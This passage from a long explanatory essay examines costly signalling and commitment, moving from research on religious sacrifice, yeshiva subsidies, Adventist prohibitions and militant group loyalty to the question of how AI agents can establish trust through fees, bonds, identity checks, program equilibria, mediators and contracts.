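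Trust does not rise steadily with cost. Chvaja, Chinchilla and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with more than 1,700 people, using the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela as their example. The paper on the Czech experiment reports that participants found foot pilgrims more trustworthy than people who attended mass, but that this gap was smaller than the one between mass-goers and people in a secular activity. This suggests that making some sacrifice adds more trust than making a much larger one adds beyond that, although the comparison with a secular activity also changes the religious setting.

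Singh and Henrich (2020), in *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?*, studied the shamans of the Mentawai, a people on the Indonesian island of Siberut. They asked 96 villagers to compare two invented shamans who both followed all the usual taboos. One also gave up certain prized meats, or sex with his wife, while the other merely disliked chilli. They analysed the answers of the 68 villagers who passed checks on comprehension and consistency.

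| Question | Chance of choosing the self-denying shaman |
|---|---|
| Who believes more strongly? | 92% |
| Who is more cooperative? | 88% |
| Who has more supernatural power? | 84% |
| Who is more different from ordinary people? | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar but weaker when the excluded villagers were counted. These results fit both the signalling account and Henrich's account of credibility-enhancing displays, but the experiment didn't measure whether observers went on to adopt the shaman's beliefs. Singh and Henrich cite a closer test of that, in which people were more likely to bet that a story was true after seeing others put money on it.

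Shamans have good reasons to make this impression. Patients' families give them meat for healing, and one shaman took part in 14 of the 44 ceremonies the researchers had records of. But the impression may not depend only on how much a shaman gives up. Shamans must never eat flounder, a sea fish that villagers in the interior don't encounter and that nobody listed as a favourite food. Singh and Henrich suggest that giving up a strange animal can make a shaman seem less like other people even if it is no great loss.

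### From ritual to payment

In both the laboratory and field studies, people who chose to make a sacrifice cooperated more, though their cooperation did not always extend to outsiders. The results are less consistent on whether sacrifice itself makes people more cooperative. In the laboratory, an imposed payment had almost no effect. On the religious kibbutzim, the gap between religious men and women suggested that public prayer did more than reveal who was already cooperative. However, a single loss of 30 cents is too different from years of prayer for either result to refute the other.

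Money is also an unusual signal because players need it to cooperate. In *Biased cost and benefit estimations facilitate the effectiveness of cooperative costly signals*, Kundtová Klocová, Čellárová and colleagues (2024) used tedious work instead. To join the signalling group, participants had to copy text for either 90 seconds or ten minutes. The researchers concluded that even a small cost was enough, and that cooperative people became less likely to choose the signal as the cost rose.

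The result changed when the text had a religious meaning. In a follow-up with 473 religious and secular Americans, the task was to copy the names of biblical books. Religiousness strongly predicted who chose the long task, but not who chose the short one. Participants' expectations about cooperation didn't explain this, so Kundtová Klocová and colleagues believe religious people got something else out of the work. LEVYNA, the Masaryk University laboratory that ran many of these experiments, similarly concludes from three studies with 1,341 participants that the same signal can be worth more to committed people than to others.

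This is some of the direct evidence, missing from field studies, that costs or benefits differ with commitment. It also shows what is lost when the signal is only a payment. A dollar is worth much the same to a believer and a sceptic, so paying it distinguishes them only if they expect different things from the group. A payment between strangers also lacks the shared ordeal, an audience that might adopt the belief, and the years in which neighbours can find out whether a devout person is honest.

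Researchers disagree about whether sacrifice strengthens a group only when its members have shared beliefs or a spiritual setting. In an article for Oxford University Press, Aimone and colleagues argue that it can strengthen any group. *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* compared 11 real groups and found that American fraternities demanded more of their members than social clubs did, but fraternity members trusted one another no more. It attributes this to the absence of repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. Another possible explanation is that the kind of cost matters more than the setting. In the experiment by Aimone and colleagues, the sacrifice made it less profitable to contribute little for as long as people remained members, whereas a past fee or ordeal gives them no such reason to contribute.

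## Where costly requirements fail or do harm

Demanding a lot from members does not always strengthen a group. Among the nineteenth-century communes that Sosis and Bressler studied, strict rules were associated with longer survival only in religious communes. Wilson, in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, points out that the theory of costly commitment does not mention religion, so strict rules should have helped secular communes too.

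### Rules that members can question

One explanation is that secular rules usually have a practical purpose, so members can see whether they work. Suppose a commune bans private gardens because it expects shared fields to produce more food. Each member loses 6 by giving up a garden and gains 10 from better harvests if the ban works. A member who is 80% sure that it works expects to gain 8, which is more than the 6 lost. If the chance of a poor harvest is 20% when the ban works and 80% when it doesn't, one poor harvest lowers the member's confidence to 50%. The expected gain is then only 5, so the ban no longer seems worthwhile. Someone who keeps a rule for the sake of a reward after death never sees comparable evidence against it.

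Signalling theory's explanation is that secular members expected no divine reward for their sacrifices. But a secular sacrifice can also indicate cooperation, as it did when kibbutz members handed over salaries they earned outside. Many secular communes may also have run out of money or lost their land before strict rules had much time to make a difference.

Some evidence suggests that sacred beliefs protect requirements from criticism, but they don't keep the requirements fixed. In *Subsidized Sacrifice*, Berman (1999) describes how ultra-Orthodox Judaism arose in nineteenth-century Europe under the slogan "All innovation is prohibited by the Torah". Yet the movement itself innovated by turning customs of dress, language and diet into religious duties, and it demanded more of its members than earlier Jewish communities had. Members could hardly object that the rules were new, because the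 movement presented them as ancient. This suggests that sacred beliefs may also make it easier for a group to add requirements.

### Subsidies that raise the price of membership

Israel's ultra-Orthodox community shows how far such demands can grow. Its men study religious texts in seminaries called yeshivas. The first Israeli government exempted about 400 students from military service, many of them refugees from destroyed European yeshivas. The government lifted this limit in 1977, and by the late 1990s about 3,000 men a year were receiving deferments, 7.5% of those newly eligible for the draft. Deferred students had to study full time and could not work, even part time. The state also paid stipends to married students.

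The share of ultra-Orthodox men in Israel aged 25 to 54 who studied full time instead of working rose from 41% in 1980 to 60% in 1996. The average man stayed in yeshiva, a religious school, until he was 40. A family with a father in yeshiva had 4.5 children at home on average and 42% of the income of a typical two-parent Israeli family. A 35-year-old student could have earned more than twice his stipend by working.

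Avoiding the army doesn't fully explain this. Men became permanently exempt from service at 41, or at 35 if they had five children, yet 46% of those aged 41 to 45 were still in yeshiva. A love of learning doesn't explain it either, because ultra-Orthodox men in richer communities abroad rarely studied full time past their mid-twenties. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men aged 25 or older studied full time.

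Berman's *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* explains the difference with a club model in which study signals commitment. Abroad, a young man who gives up a few years' earnings to study shows that he is committed. In Israel, he may only be avoiding the army, so he has to stay longer to show the same commitment. Stipends worsen the problem by making each year of study less of a sacrifice.

Subsidies also make membership more attractive to free riders. In the earlier example, membership is worth 10 to a committed person and 4 to a free rider, so any cost between 4 and 10 deters only the free rider. The table shows how various benefits change the lowest cost that keeps free riders out, and what a committed member gains after paying it.

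| Benefit from the state | Membership's value to the committed | Membership's value to free riders | Lowest cost that separates them | Committed member's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | Just over 4 | About 6 |
| 3 for every member | 13 | 7 | Just over 7 | About 6 |
| Exemption worth 2 to the committed and 5 to free riders | 12 | 9 | Just over 9 | About 3 |
| 3 for everyone, members or not | 10 | 4 | Just over 4 | About 9 |

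In the second row, the state pays 3 per member, but members are no better off because the community has to raise its requirement by the same amount. The exemption in the third row leaves members worse off than they would be with no benefit. This could happen if free riders want to avoid the army more than committed members do. But a payment to everyone doesn't make joining more attractive, so committed members keep all of it. Berman therefore recommended replacing benefits tied to yeshiva study with job training and family support for all Israelis who needed them.

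The best evidence that subsidies increased study comes from comparing two groups within the community. In 1984 ultra-Orthodox Jews of Middle Eastern and North African origin formed their own political party, Shas, and soon won much more state funding for their institutions. The share of their men aged 25 to 54 studying full time rose from 38% in the early 1980s to 53.9% in the mid-1990s. Among ultra-Orthodox men of European origin, whose funding rose less sharply, the share rose from 46.8% to 54.4%. But Shas also built its own schools and attracted new supporters, so money may not explain the whole difference.

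Whether the extra years worked as a signal is less certain. The economist Yoram Weiss objected that a community already knows a man well by age 40. Berman replied that students say they remain untested until they leave, and that fathers of that age will soon need the community's help to buy apartments for their children. Another possibility is pooling, where most men study into middle age and someone who leaves early may look uncommitted, even though staying reveals very little.

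Whichever explanation is right, the pattern lasted. Prospect's *An Orthodox challenge* reports that 21% of ultra-Orthodox men aged 35 to 54 were not employed in 1979, and that two-thirds were not working for a living by 2008. Much of the burden fell on people who had not chosen it. In the late 1990s about 110,000 children lived in households headed by a father in yeshiva, and taxpayers supplied most of those households' income.

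### Requirements at the wrong level

A requirement can also become too costly without anyone changing it. The Seventh-day Adventist Church prohibits or strongly discourages members from producing tobacco, coffee and tea. The rule costs farmers nothing where these crops grow badly, but it can cost them a lot where the soil is suitable and export prices are high. The church doesn't control those prices, so researchers can more easily separate the effect of the cost from the church's reasons for the rule.

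Montero, Yang and Yentzen (2026), in *The Price of Faith*, calculated how much revenue per hectare the prohibition cost farmers across sub-Saharan Africa from 1991 to 2022 and compared this with membership in nearly 200 of the Adventist church's local units. Net membership growth was 10.4 percentage points lower when the prohibition cost farmers revenue than when it cost them nothing, and 19.3 points lower when the cost was in its top quarter. General changes in farm income didn't explain the result. The effect was smaller where Adventists made up more of the population, perhaps because leaving would have meant losing more friends and neighbours.

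Surveys from 2017 to 2022 showed that when the cost rose, remaining members also became less satisfied and less committed, and consumed more alcohol and tobacco. They reported hearing less from pastors about healthy living, the teaching behind the prohibition. This is further evidence that a church can relax a sacred rule, at least in how strongly it promotes it. The church also opened more schools and health facilities where costs had risen.

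Montero and colleagues think the fall in satisfaction conflicts with the club model, in which sacrifice benefits those who stay. It conflicts only partly, because Iannaccone's model has a best level of strictness, and a rise in coffee prices can easily push the cost above that level. The fall in commitment is harder to reconcile with screening, because average commitment should rise if the least committed people leave. Any such increase must have been smaller than the loss of commitment among those who stayed.

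How strict a group should be also depends on whom it hopes to attract. In the Faith Communities Today survey of American congregations in 2000, conservative Protestant churches that strongly emphasised abstaining from alcohol had 73% higher odds of growing than other conservative churches. In moderate churches the odds were 55% higher, but in liberal ones the emphasis wasn't linked to growth. Liberal Protestants don't object to alcohol much more than people with no religion do, so the rule may have seemed pointless to likely recruits. Emphasising abstinence from sex before marriage was linked to growth in all three kinds of church. The survey covered only participating denominations, and it can't show whether strict teaching caused the growth.

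The usual evidence that requirements can be too low is the decline of the more lenient "mainline" churches in the United States, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians. Their share of American Protestants fell from more than 60% in the 1950s to about 40% in the 1990s, while conservative churches such as the Southern Baptists grew. Kelley developed his argument for strictness to explain this change. According to the club model, free riders had weakened the lenient churches.

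Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, found a simpler explanation for most of the shift toward conservative churches. Women in those churches had more children and had them earlier, which accounted for 76% of the shift among Protestants born between 1903 and 1973. People raised in mainline churches were no more likely to switch to conservative ones than before. Most of the rest of the shift occurred because fewer people were leaving conservative churches for mainline ones.

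This weakens the argument from church growth, but it doesn't show that strictness is useless. Strict churches may have become better at keeping the people they raised. Their rules could also partly explain the larger families. Berman argues that prohibitions make paid work less rewarding and so encourage people to have more children. Neither Kelley nor Iannaccone was mainly trying to explain growth, and a small church whose members all contribute may be stronger than a large one whose members rarely attend.

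Hout and colleagues measured which churches people belonged to but not how much they contributed, so their study can't show whether lenient churches had more free riders. The evidence that excessive requirements drive people away is therefore stronger than the evidence that low requirements let free riders in. The club model also does not easily explain why some lenient churches survive. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, calls this a "counterintuitive gap" in a theory that explains the success of strict sects well.

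### Paying in order to cheat

A requirement that deters ordinary free riders may not deter someone who expects to steal a large sum. Securities regulators use the term affinity fraud for investment scams aimed at a religious, ethnic or other close-knit community, often run by people who belong to it or pretend to. In the 4-to-10 example, a swindler who could take 3 from each of 50 trusting members would value membership at 150, so no rite that committed members would accept could deter the swindler.

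The rite may even make the fraud easier. If it has kept out ordinary free riders for years, members have good reason to trust anyone who performs it and may not check where their money goes. A swindler also gains more by joining when members entrust more to one another. A rite made demanding enough to screen people who want company and occasional help is therefore poor evidence about someone who asks to manage the members' savings.

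Other cheats only pretend to meet the requirement. An Israeli government commission found that 40% of yeshiva students investigated on suspicion of breaking the terms of their draft deferments had done so, either by working or by studying at a different yeshiva. The army put the figure at 20%. Because these students were already under suspicion, the rate among all students was presumably lower. Inspections can catch a man who claims to be studying while he is at work, but not a swindler who attends every service, because the swindler has met the requirement.

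### Loyal groups that harm outsiders

A requirement can also do harm by working as intended. Berman and Laitin (2008) argue in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* that militant groups depend unusually heavily on loyalty, because one defector can ruin an operation or expose everyone involved. Their example is a road where any guard could rob a passing convoy.

Suppose a convoy is worth 100 and ten guards share that amount if it arrives safely. A loyal guard gets 10 and a guard who steals the convoy gets 100, so something other than the money must make loyalty worth at least 90 more to him, such as a sense of religious duty or services the group provides to his family. The convoy gets through only if all ten guards stay loyal, so small differences in loyalty matter a great deal. If each guard has a 90% chance of staying loyal, the convoy gets through 35% of the time, compared with 90% of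 the time if each has a 99% chance.

Berman and Laitin use this reasoning to explain why the Taliban, who had relatively little military experience, succeeded where Afghan warlords had failed. Many Taliban had spent years in religious seminaries that taught few marketable skills. Men with poor prospects elsewhere may have been more willing to make this sacrifice, and they had less to gain by defecting. The seminaries may also have caused the poor prospects by keeping students from other work and training. In 1994 the group secured a trade route through Kandahar, and food prices fell. It later conquered about 90% of the country, so the loyalty that had protected traders also helped impose the group's rule on other Afghans.

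Members of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, made a different sacrifice by taking part in low-level violence that could lead to long prison terms. This signal itself harms outsiders, and subsidies can increase the harm for the same reason as in the yeshivas. If foreign donors make membership more attractive, the group needs a more demanding test, which could mean acts that carry longer sentences.

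To test the club model, Berman and Laitin compared attacks in Israel and Lebanon between 1968 and 2006. They expected groups that provided social services to be more lethal, because members had more to lose by defecting.

| Groups | Attacks | People killed | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas and Hezbollah, which provide social services | 160 | 862 | 5.4 |
| Other groups, which do not | 228 | 519 | 2.3 |

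Palestinian Islamic Jihad had much the same theology as Hamas but no network of social services. Its attacks killed 2.9 people on average, compared with 5.9 for Hamas. This suggests that theology alone doesn't explain the difference. But only two organisations in the data provided services, and they may have been more lethal for other reasons, such as funding or training. Berman and Laitin argue that size doesn't explain the difference, since Fatah was larger than Hamas but less lethal.

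The comparison also measures what members received from the group, not what they gave up to join. It is therefore stronger evidence that valuable benefits keep members loyal than that sacrifice identifies loyal people. Berman and Laitin conclude from it that governments could weaken such groups by providing good schools, health care and policing, so that people depend less on the militants.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta makes a related argument about ordinary criminals, who can't rely on courts or contracts and have to worry about informers. Committing a serious crime in front of one's partners convinces them because an undercover police officer usually couldn't do it. It also gives them evidence they could use against the offender later, so the crime works partly as a signal and partly as a bond. Much of the burden of building this trust falls on the victim of the crime.

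### Conditions the failures share

Several of these requirements failed because outside events changed how much members gave up or gained by belonging. Subsidies made yeshiva study less of a sacrifice, crop prices made Adventist membership more expensive, and the chance to steal savings makes almost any requirement worth meeting for a swindler. A fixed requirement works only while the gap between committed people and free riders stays roughly the same as when the group set the requirement.

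Groups are also easier to deceive when they judge members only by what they sacrifice. A congregation that audits its investments can catch a swindler who wouldn't be deterred by religious rites, and an army that doesn't need to know who is devout can't be misled by how long a man studies. Secular communes had the opposite problem if their members could see a rule's results and stopped believing in it.

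Finally, a requirement often burdens people other than those who set it. Children and taxpayers had no say in how long men stayed in yeshiva, and the victims of militant groups had no say in how those groups tested recruits. Better screening by militant groups makes the problem worse, because a test of loyalty to the group doesn't show how its members will treat outsiders.

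## Commitment devices when the parties are AI agents

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues suggested that agents with partly conflicting interests, machines as well as people, can sometimes communicate credibly through costly signals. They cited theory that Spence developed to explain why workers get degrees and Zahavi to explain why peacocks have long trains. Workers spend their own years on a degree and peacocks carry their own trains, but an AI agent usually spends someone else's money, may stop running when its task ends, and can run as many copies. Each of these differences makes a sacrifice weaker evidence about the agent that made it.

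### What an agent can lose, and who pays

An AI agent has no body to injure or free time to give up. It can use up money, computing time or opportunities, but these influence its choices only if its training or instructions make it try to conserve them. Suppose a hospital tells its purchasing agent to obtain syringes at any price, and the agent offers a supplier gloves in exchange. The agent will pay a $500 fee as readily as a $5 one, whether or not it plans to ship the gloves, so the supplier can't infer its plans from the fee.

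Because the hospital bears the loss, the payment is better evidence about the hospital than about its agent. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between principals. A fee directly addresses only the horizontal problem, since a sincere hospital could pay it and still have an agent that misreads its instructions and ships nothing. However, a financial penalty can affect the agent's conduct indirectly, by giving the principal a reason to choose its agent carefully and check its work.

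Signalling also depends on the sender still being there later. A devotee who carries a kavadi up the temple steps is the same person the neighbours deal with next year. With AI agents, only the principal's account lasts. The copy of an agent that pays a fee on Monday may be gone by Tuesday, and its replacement under the same account name may run on a different model or follow different instructions. If the principal clears the agent's memory after every task, hardship also can't change the agent in the way it may change a person.

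### Effort is no longer scarce

Many human signals consist of effort, not money. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for an observable act that certifies a hidden fact about someone's mind. A careful apology, for example, shows that the writer understands the harm and values the relationship enough to spend time thinking about it. Such acts are convincing because of a principle Wojtowicz and DeDeo call "one person, one brain". Nobody can buy more attention, so attention given to one person is unavailable to everyone else.

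AI tools let people produce text, such as an apology, with almost no thought. In experiments that Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Light use, such as correcting spelling, made no difference.

The damage depends on how AI changes the cost of the signal. In Spence's example, an education threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two kinds of worker, because education costs the more productive workers half as much. If AI halves both costs, everyone can profitably reach that threshold, but the employer can restore the separation by raising the threshold to between 2 and 4. If AI makes the cost the same for everyone, no threshold can separate them.

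When AI agents send the signals themselves, the costs are probably equal for those that intend to deliver and those that don't. Two agents that run on the same model can each write a detailed delivery plan for a few cents, whatever they intend. If a partner asks for more effort, the principal can start another copy. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a similar problem between an AI system and its own user. It treats high-quality output as the system's costly signal, and argues that output that only looks competent dilutes this signal and leaves the user to check the work.

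Wojtowicz and DeDeo also discuss proofs of knowledge, in which someone does something that would be almost impossible without certain knowledge or skill. AI weakens the everyday versions, because a job candidate can pass the interviewer's questions to a language model. Cryptographic versions still work between machines. For example, an agent can prove that it holds a hospital's secret signing key without revealing the key. This helps establish whom the agent represents, but an agent that intends to cheat can give the same proof just as easily.

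Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that losing a signal can be an improvement, since signals are wasteful, but they expect the loss to hurt people who have no institution to vouch for them. A student without a recognised degree could once impress a professor with a thoughtful email. An unknown AI agent is in a similar position, though it may be able to offer money.

### Three ways to pay

In the hospital swap, each agent gets 2 if both ship and 1 if neither does. If only one ships, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whether a payment makes the agents more trustworthy depends on when they make it and whether they can get it back.

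Suppose first that the agents meet only once, and each burns 1.5 units of payoff beforehand to show good faith. The table shows one agent's payoff with that loss already subtracted.

| | Partner ships | Partner keeps its goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent ships** | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Agent keeps its goods** | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Keeping the goods is still better by 1 in both columns. The money is gone whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect the choice.

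The payment doesn't identify honest agents either. Without trust, neither agent ships and each gets 1. An honest agent that burns 1.5 to win its partner's trust ends up with 0.5, so it does better by not paying. A cheat that does the same ends up with 1.5. A required payment of 1.5 would therefore attract only cheats. If the payment were below 1, both kinds would make it, and if it were above 2, neither would.

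Burning money can reveal a player's plan in other games. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, give the example of two friends who want to eat lunch together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one whose favourite they chose gets 10 and the other gets 1. If they end up in different places, each gets −1. If the first friend visibly burns 1 before they choose, giving in would leave that friend with 0 at best, so burning makes sense only for someone who plans to insist. The second friend can work this out and goes along. In the hospital swap, the same reasoning suggests that an agent that burns money plans to keep its own goods, because burning makes sense only if the agent expects its partner to ship, and an agent that expects this does best by not shipping.

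Now suppose each agent deposits the 1.5 as a bond and loses it only if it fails to ship. As the first section showed, any bond above 1 makes shipping the better choice whatever the partner does.

The holder of the bond may misjudge who shipped. If it catches a share *d* of cheats and wrongly penalises a share *f* of honest agents, the bond has to exceed 1/(*d* − *f*). If it catches half of all cheats and wrongly penalises one honest agent in twenty, the minimum is about 2.2, and a bond of that size loses an honest agent about 0.11 per deal on average.

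A fee can work without such a judge if the agents deal with each other repeatedly and have to pay again for every new partner. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, showed that a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust and cooperation, even though cheats in their model can leave for another partner before their victims can punish them. Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, sets out the conditions for this and tests them in simulations.

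Suppose that after each round an agent has a 0.8 chance of playing another, so it can expect to play five rounds in total. An honest agent pays a fee *F* once, stays with its partner and earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 10 − *F*. A serial cheat finds a new honest partner every round, earning 3 and paying *F* each time, for an expected total of 15 − 5*F*.

| Fee per partner | Honest agent's total | Serial cheat's total |
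|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.25 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −10 |

Honesty earns more than serial cheating if the fee is above 1.25. Each agent would earn 5 over the five rounds if nobody paid fees and everybody always defected, so honest agents still do better than that if the fee is below 5.

An agent can't recover any fee it pays, just as it can't recover money burned before a single meeting. The fee deters cheating only because the agent may have to pay it again. Cheating gains an agent 1 now but carries a 0.8 chance of needing a new partner and paying the fee *F* again, so it isn't worthwhile if 0.8*F* is above 1. The fee can deter cheating without revealing anything about the agent that pays it.

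Exchanging gifts must involve a real loss. If the agents paid each other 3, the two payments would cancel out and a cheat could start again for free. Corbett's gifts therefore cost the giver more than they are worth to the receiver, which fits Carmichael and Macleod's prediction that customary gifts may have little practical use.

Competition may also push the fee down. In one of Corbett's simulations, some honest agents exchanged gifts of 10 while others insisted on 13, and those that accepted the smaller gift earned more on average. Partners competing for business could undercut one another in the same way until cheating became profitable. Corbett suggests adding ever smaller gifts to the simulation to find the size at which that happens.

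### Copies and cheap identities

A fee for each partner fails if cheats can reuse one payment. Corbett simulated 100 agents with different payoffs, for which the fee had to exceed 12. When the fee was a gift costing 13, cooperation spread, and honest agents earned 23.78 on average, compared with 3.77 without gifts. Corbett then let cheats pass each gift they received on to their next victim, so each cheat had to buy only one. The cheats took over most of the population and earned 4.80 on average, more than agents had earned without gifts.

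Copying makes reuse much easier. Suppose a principal pays a fee of 3 once, and 1,000 copies of its agent show the same receipt to 1,000 partners, so each copy's share is 0.003. Even if the principal makes a new shared payment every round, each copy can expect to earn almost 15 by cheating, while an honest agent that paid the full fee earns 7. The fee would have to exceed 1,250 to deter the copies, but an honest principal with one agent won't pay more than 5.

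The partners can prevent this by requiring a payment that names the particular deal, so 1,000 copies have to pay 3,000. Bonds need the same protection. If a principal could pledge one deposit of 1.5 to 1,000 deals at once, its agents would gain 1,000 by cheating on all of them and lose only 1.5. The holder therefore has to lock up a separate deposit for each open deal.

Even a single agent can escape its past by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where someone expelled from one support forum for faking an illness could join another under a new name. In their model, players are randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see every name's full history, but anyone can switch to a new name for free.

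Under one possible rule, everyone stops cooperating forever as soon as anyone defects. This deters cheating in theory, but a single mistake or act of vandalism ends all cooperation. A more robust rule lets established players sometimes exploit newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they will be treated better once they have a good record. This discourages players from changing names, since they would have to start again as newcomers. People who traded game cards online had a similar custom, in which the newcomer mailed a card first and risked getting nothing back.

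Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than this one. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round and a share *α* of players leaves each round, the best achievable average is about

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

The average is 0.99 when 2% of players leave each round and 0.86 when 25% leave. Distrust of newcomers therefore lowers the average more as turnover rises, and an agent created for a single task is always a newcomer unless it can use its principal's record. People may also be able to buy a name with a good history; a later section covers the prices.

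Charging for each new name can also exclude poorer players. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee high enough to deter a large trading firm would then exclude a small clinic. Friedman and Resnick mention bonds as an alternative, but a bond needs a central authority to judge misconduct, and they note that people on the internet often distrust such authorities.

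Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given forum or market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the hidden letter. Other players can then treat any uncertified name with suspicion. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the identifier to the person or organisation behind the agent, since otherwise every copy of the agent could apply for its own. Even then, the limit would be weak if a principal could cheaply register new companies and get an identifier for each.

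Networks where nobody can check identities are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many false identities to gain influence or use up resources. The usual defence is the verifiable consumption of something scarce, which Gupta and colleagues call resource burning. For example, a network might require each identity to solve a difficult computing puzzle. An attacker's computing power then limits how many identities it can run, because 1,000 identities require about 1,000 times as much computation as one.

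In another test, the network assigns each identity to a different radio channel and sends a message on one of them, chosen at random. An attacker with one radio and two identities can listen to only one channel at a time, so it fails at least half the time. The test works because both identities have to respond at once. The same principle is useful for dealing with copies of an agent, which may share a receipt but can't all use the same hardware simultaneously.

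Resource burning limits how many identities a party can run but doesn't control how those identities behave. An attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power can support roughly a tenth of its identities, and many of the systems that Gupta and colleagues survey work correctly only if the attacker's share stays below a third or a quarter. Resource burning is also expensive. In May 2020, Bitcoin was using about 58 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, comparable to Bangladesh's consumption. Some newer networks instead use proof of stake, which gives each identity influence in proportion to the currency it holds. Proof of stake costs less because it doesn't use up that currency, but it gives wealthy participants more power.

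### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, programs can also read each other before deciding what to do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf. Each program can read the other's text, so a player can submit one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

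If both hospitals submit this program, the texts match, so both ship and each gets 2. If one hospital submits anything else, the texts differ, so its partner's program keeps the goods and the deviating hospital gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, so cooperation is stable even in a single meeting between strangers, with no deposit, fee or reputation.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In the hospital swap, that minimum is 1. The outcome doesn't have to be fair. If both programs specify that the second hospital always ships and the first ships only 60% of the time, the first gets 2.4 on average and the second gets 1.2. The second hospital can't do better by submitting another program, because the first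 hospital's program would respond by never shipping.

A program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own is fragile, since one extra space in either file makes both programs defect. Two developers would have to agree on the same text in advance. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't need an exact match. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

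When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which has a 5% chance of happening at each step. All the others then copy that choice, so both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 3 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1. The chain takes about 20 steps on average, which requires little computation for a short program but could require a lot for a large language model.

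Both methods assume that the program each side reads is the one that will run. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players normally can't observe each other's strategies and have reasons to misrepresent their own. For a language-model agent, an exact comparison would have to cover the prompt, the tools and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The two hospitals' agents would fail this comparison even if both were honest, because one is instructed to give up gloves and the other syringes. Reading a different model's weights doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from its weights alone.

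Conditional commitments can work without identical programs, but they must be precise. If each hospital commits to doing whatever the other does, they keep their commitments whether both ship or neither does. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoided this circularity by having each player choose a commitment device that responds to the other player's device rather than to the other player's action. Each pair of devices then leads to a definite result.

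People make some conditional commitments through law. Dafoe and colleagues cite an agreement among US states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have committed to do the same. Such an agreement takes years of legislation, but two programs could in principle reach one within seconds.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to act for them. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do in each situation. For example, the mediator might ship goods for both hospitals if both delegate to it, but hold back a hospital's goods if only that hospital delegates.

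If the second hospital delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the second doesn't delegate, the mediator keeps the first hospital's goods, which is what the first would have done itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. The hospitals need to trust the mediator to follow its published plan, but they don't need to read each other's code.

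A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. For example, the two hospitals could agree that if only one ships, the other will pay it 1.5.

| | Partner ships | Partner keeps its goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent ships** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Agent keeps its goods** | 1.5 | 1 |

Shipping is now better by 0.5 in both columns. As with the bond, any amount above 1 would work. The agents don't have to lock up money beforehand, but someone has to be able to force a cheater to pay. The hospitals also have to agree to the contract together. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result that payments each player commits to separately don't secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also point out that such transfers are sometimes impossible, for example when money can't replace what a player loses.

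Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of the hospital swap. The theorem shows that if every player strictly prefers another combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium that yields these better payoffs. For repeated play and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough, and reputation also requires players to see the records of their partners' past partners. These equilibria don't rely on empty threats, because no player would want to abandon the plan at any later stage.

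In the proof, everyone follows the better plan under the threat that if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. If the hospitals have a 0.8 chance of meeting again after each round, continued cooperation is worth 10. Cheating brings 3 at once and then 1 per round for an expected four more rounds, totaling 7. The threat sustains cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.5. Unlike in the version with entry fees, a cheater here has to keep dealing with its victim and cannot find a new partner.

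Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. An agent that expects the other to reject any contract and keep its goods gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem shows that each mechanism makes cooperation possible, but not that agents will reach it. Someone has to propose a good contract or mediator, and the others have to accept it. In tests with language models, covered in the next section, contracts and mediators produced much more cooperation than reputation did.

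The theorem depends only on the players' preferences, so it applies equally to the price-fixing sellers in the first section. A mediator that set high prices for both sellers would be just as stable, because their customers aren't players in the game.

### Known models and hidden prompts

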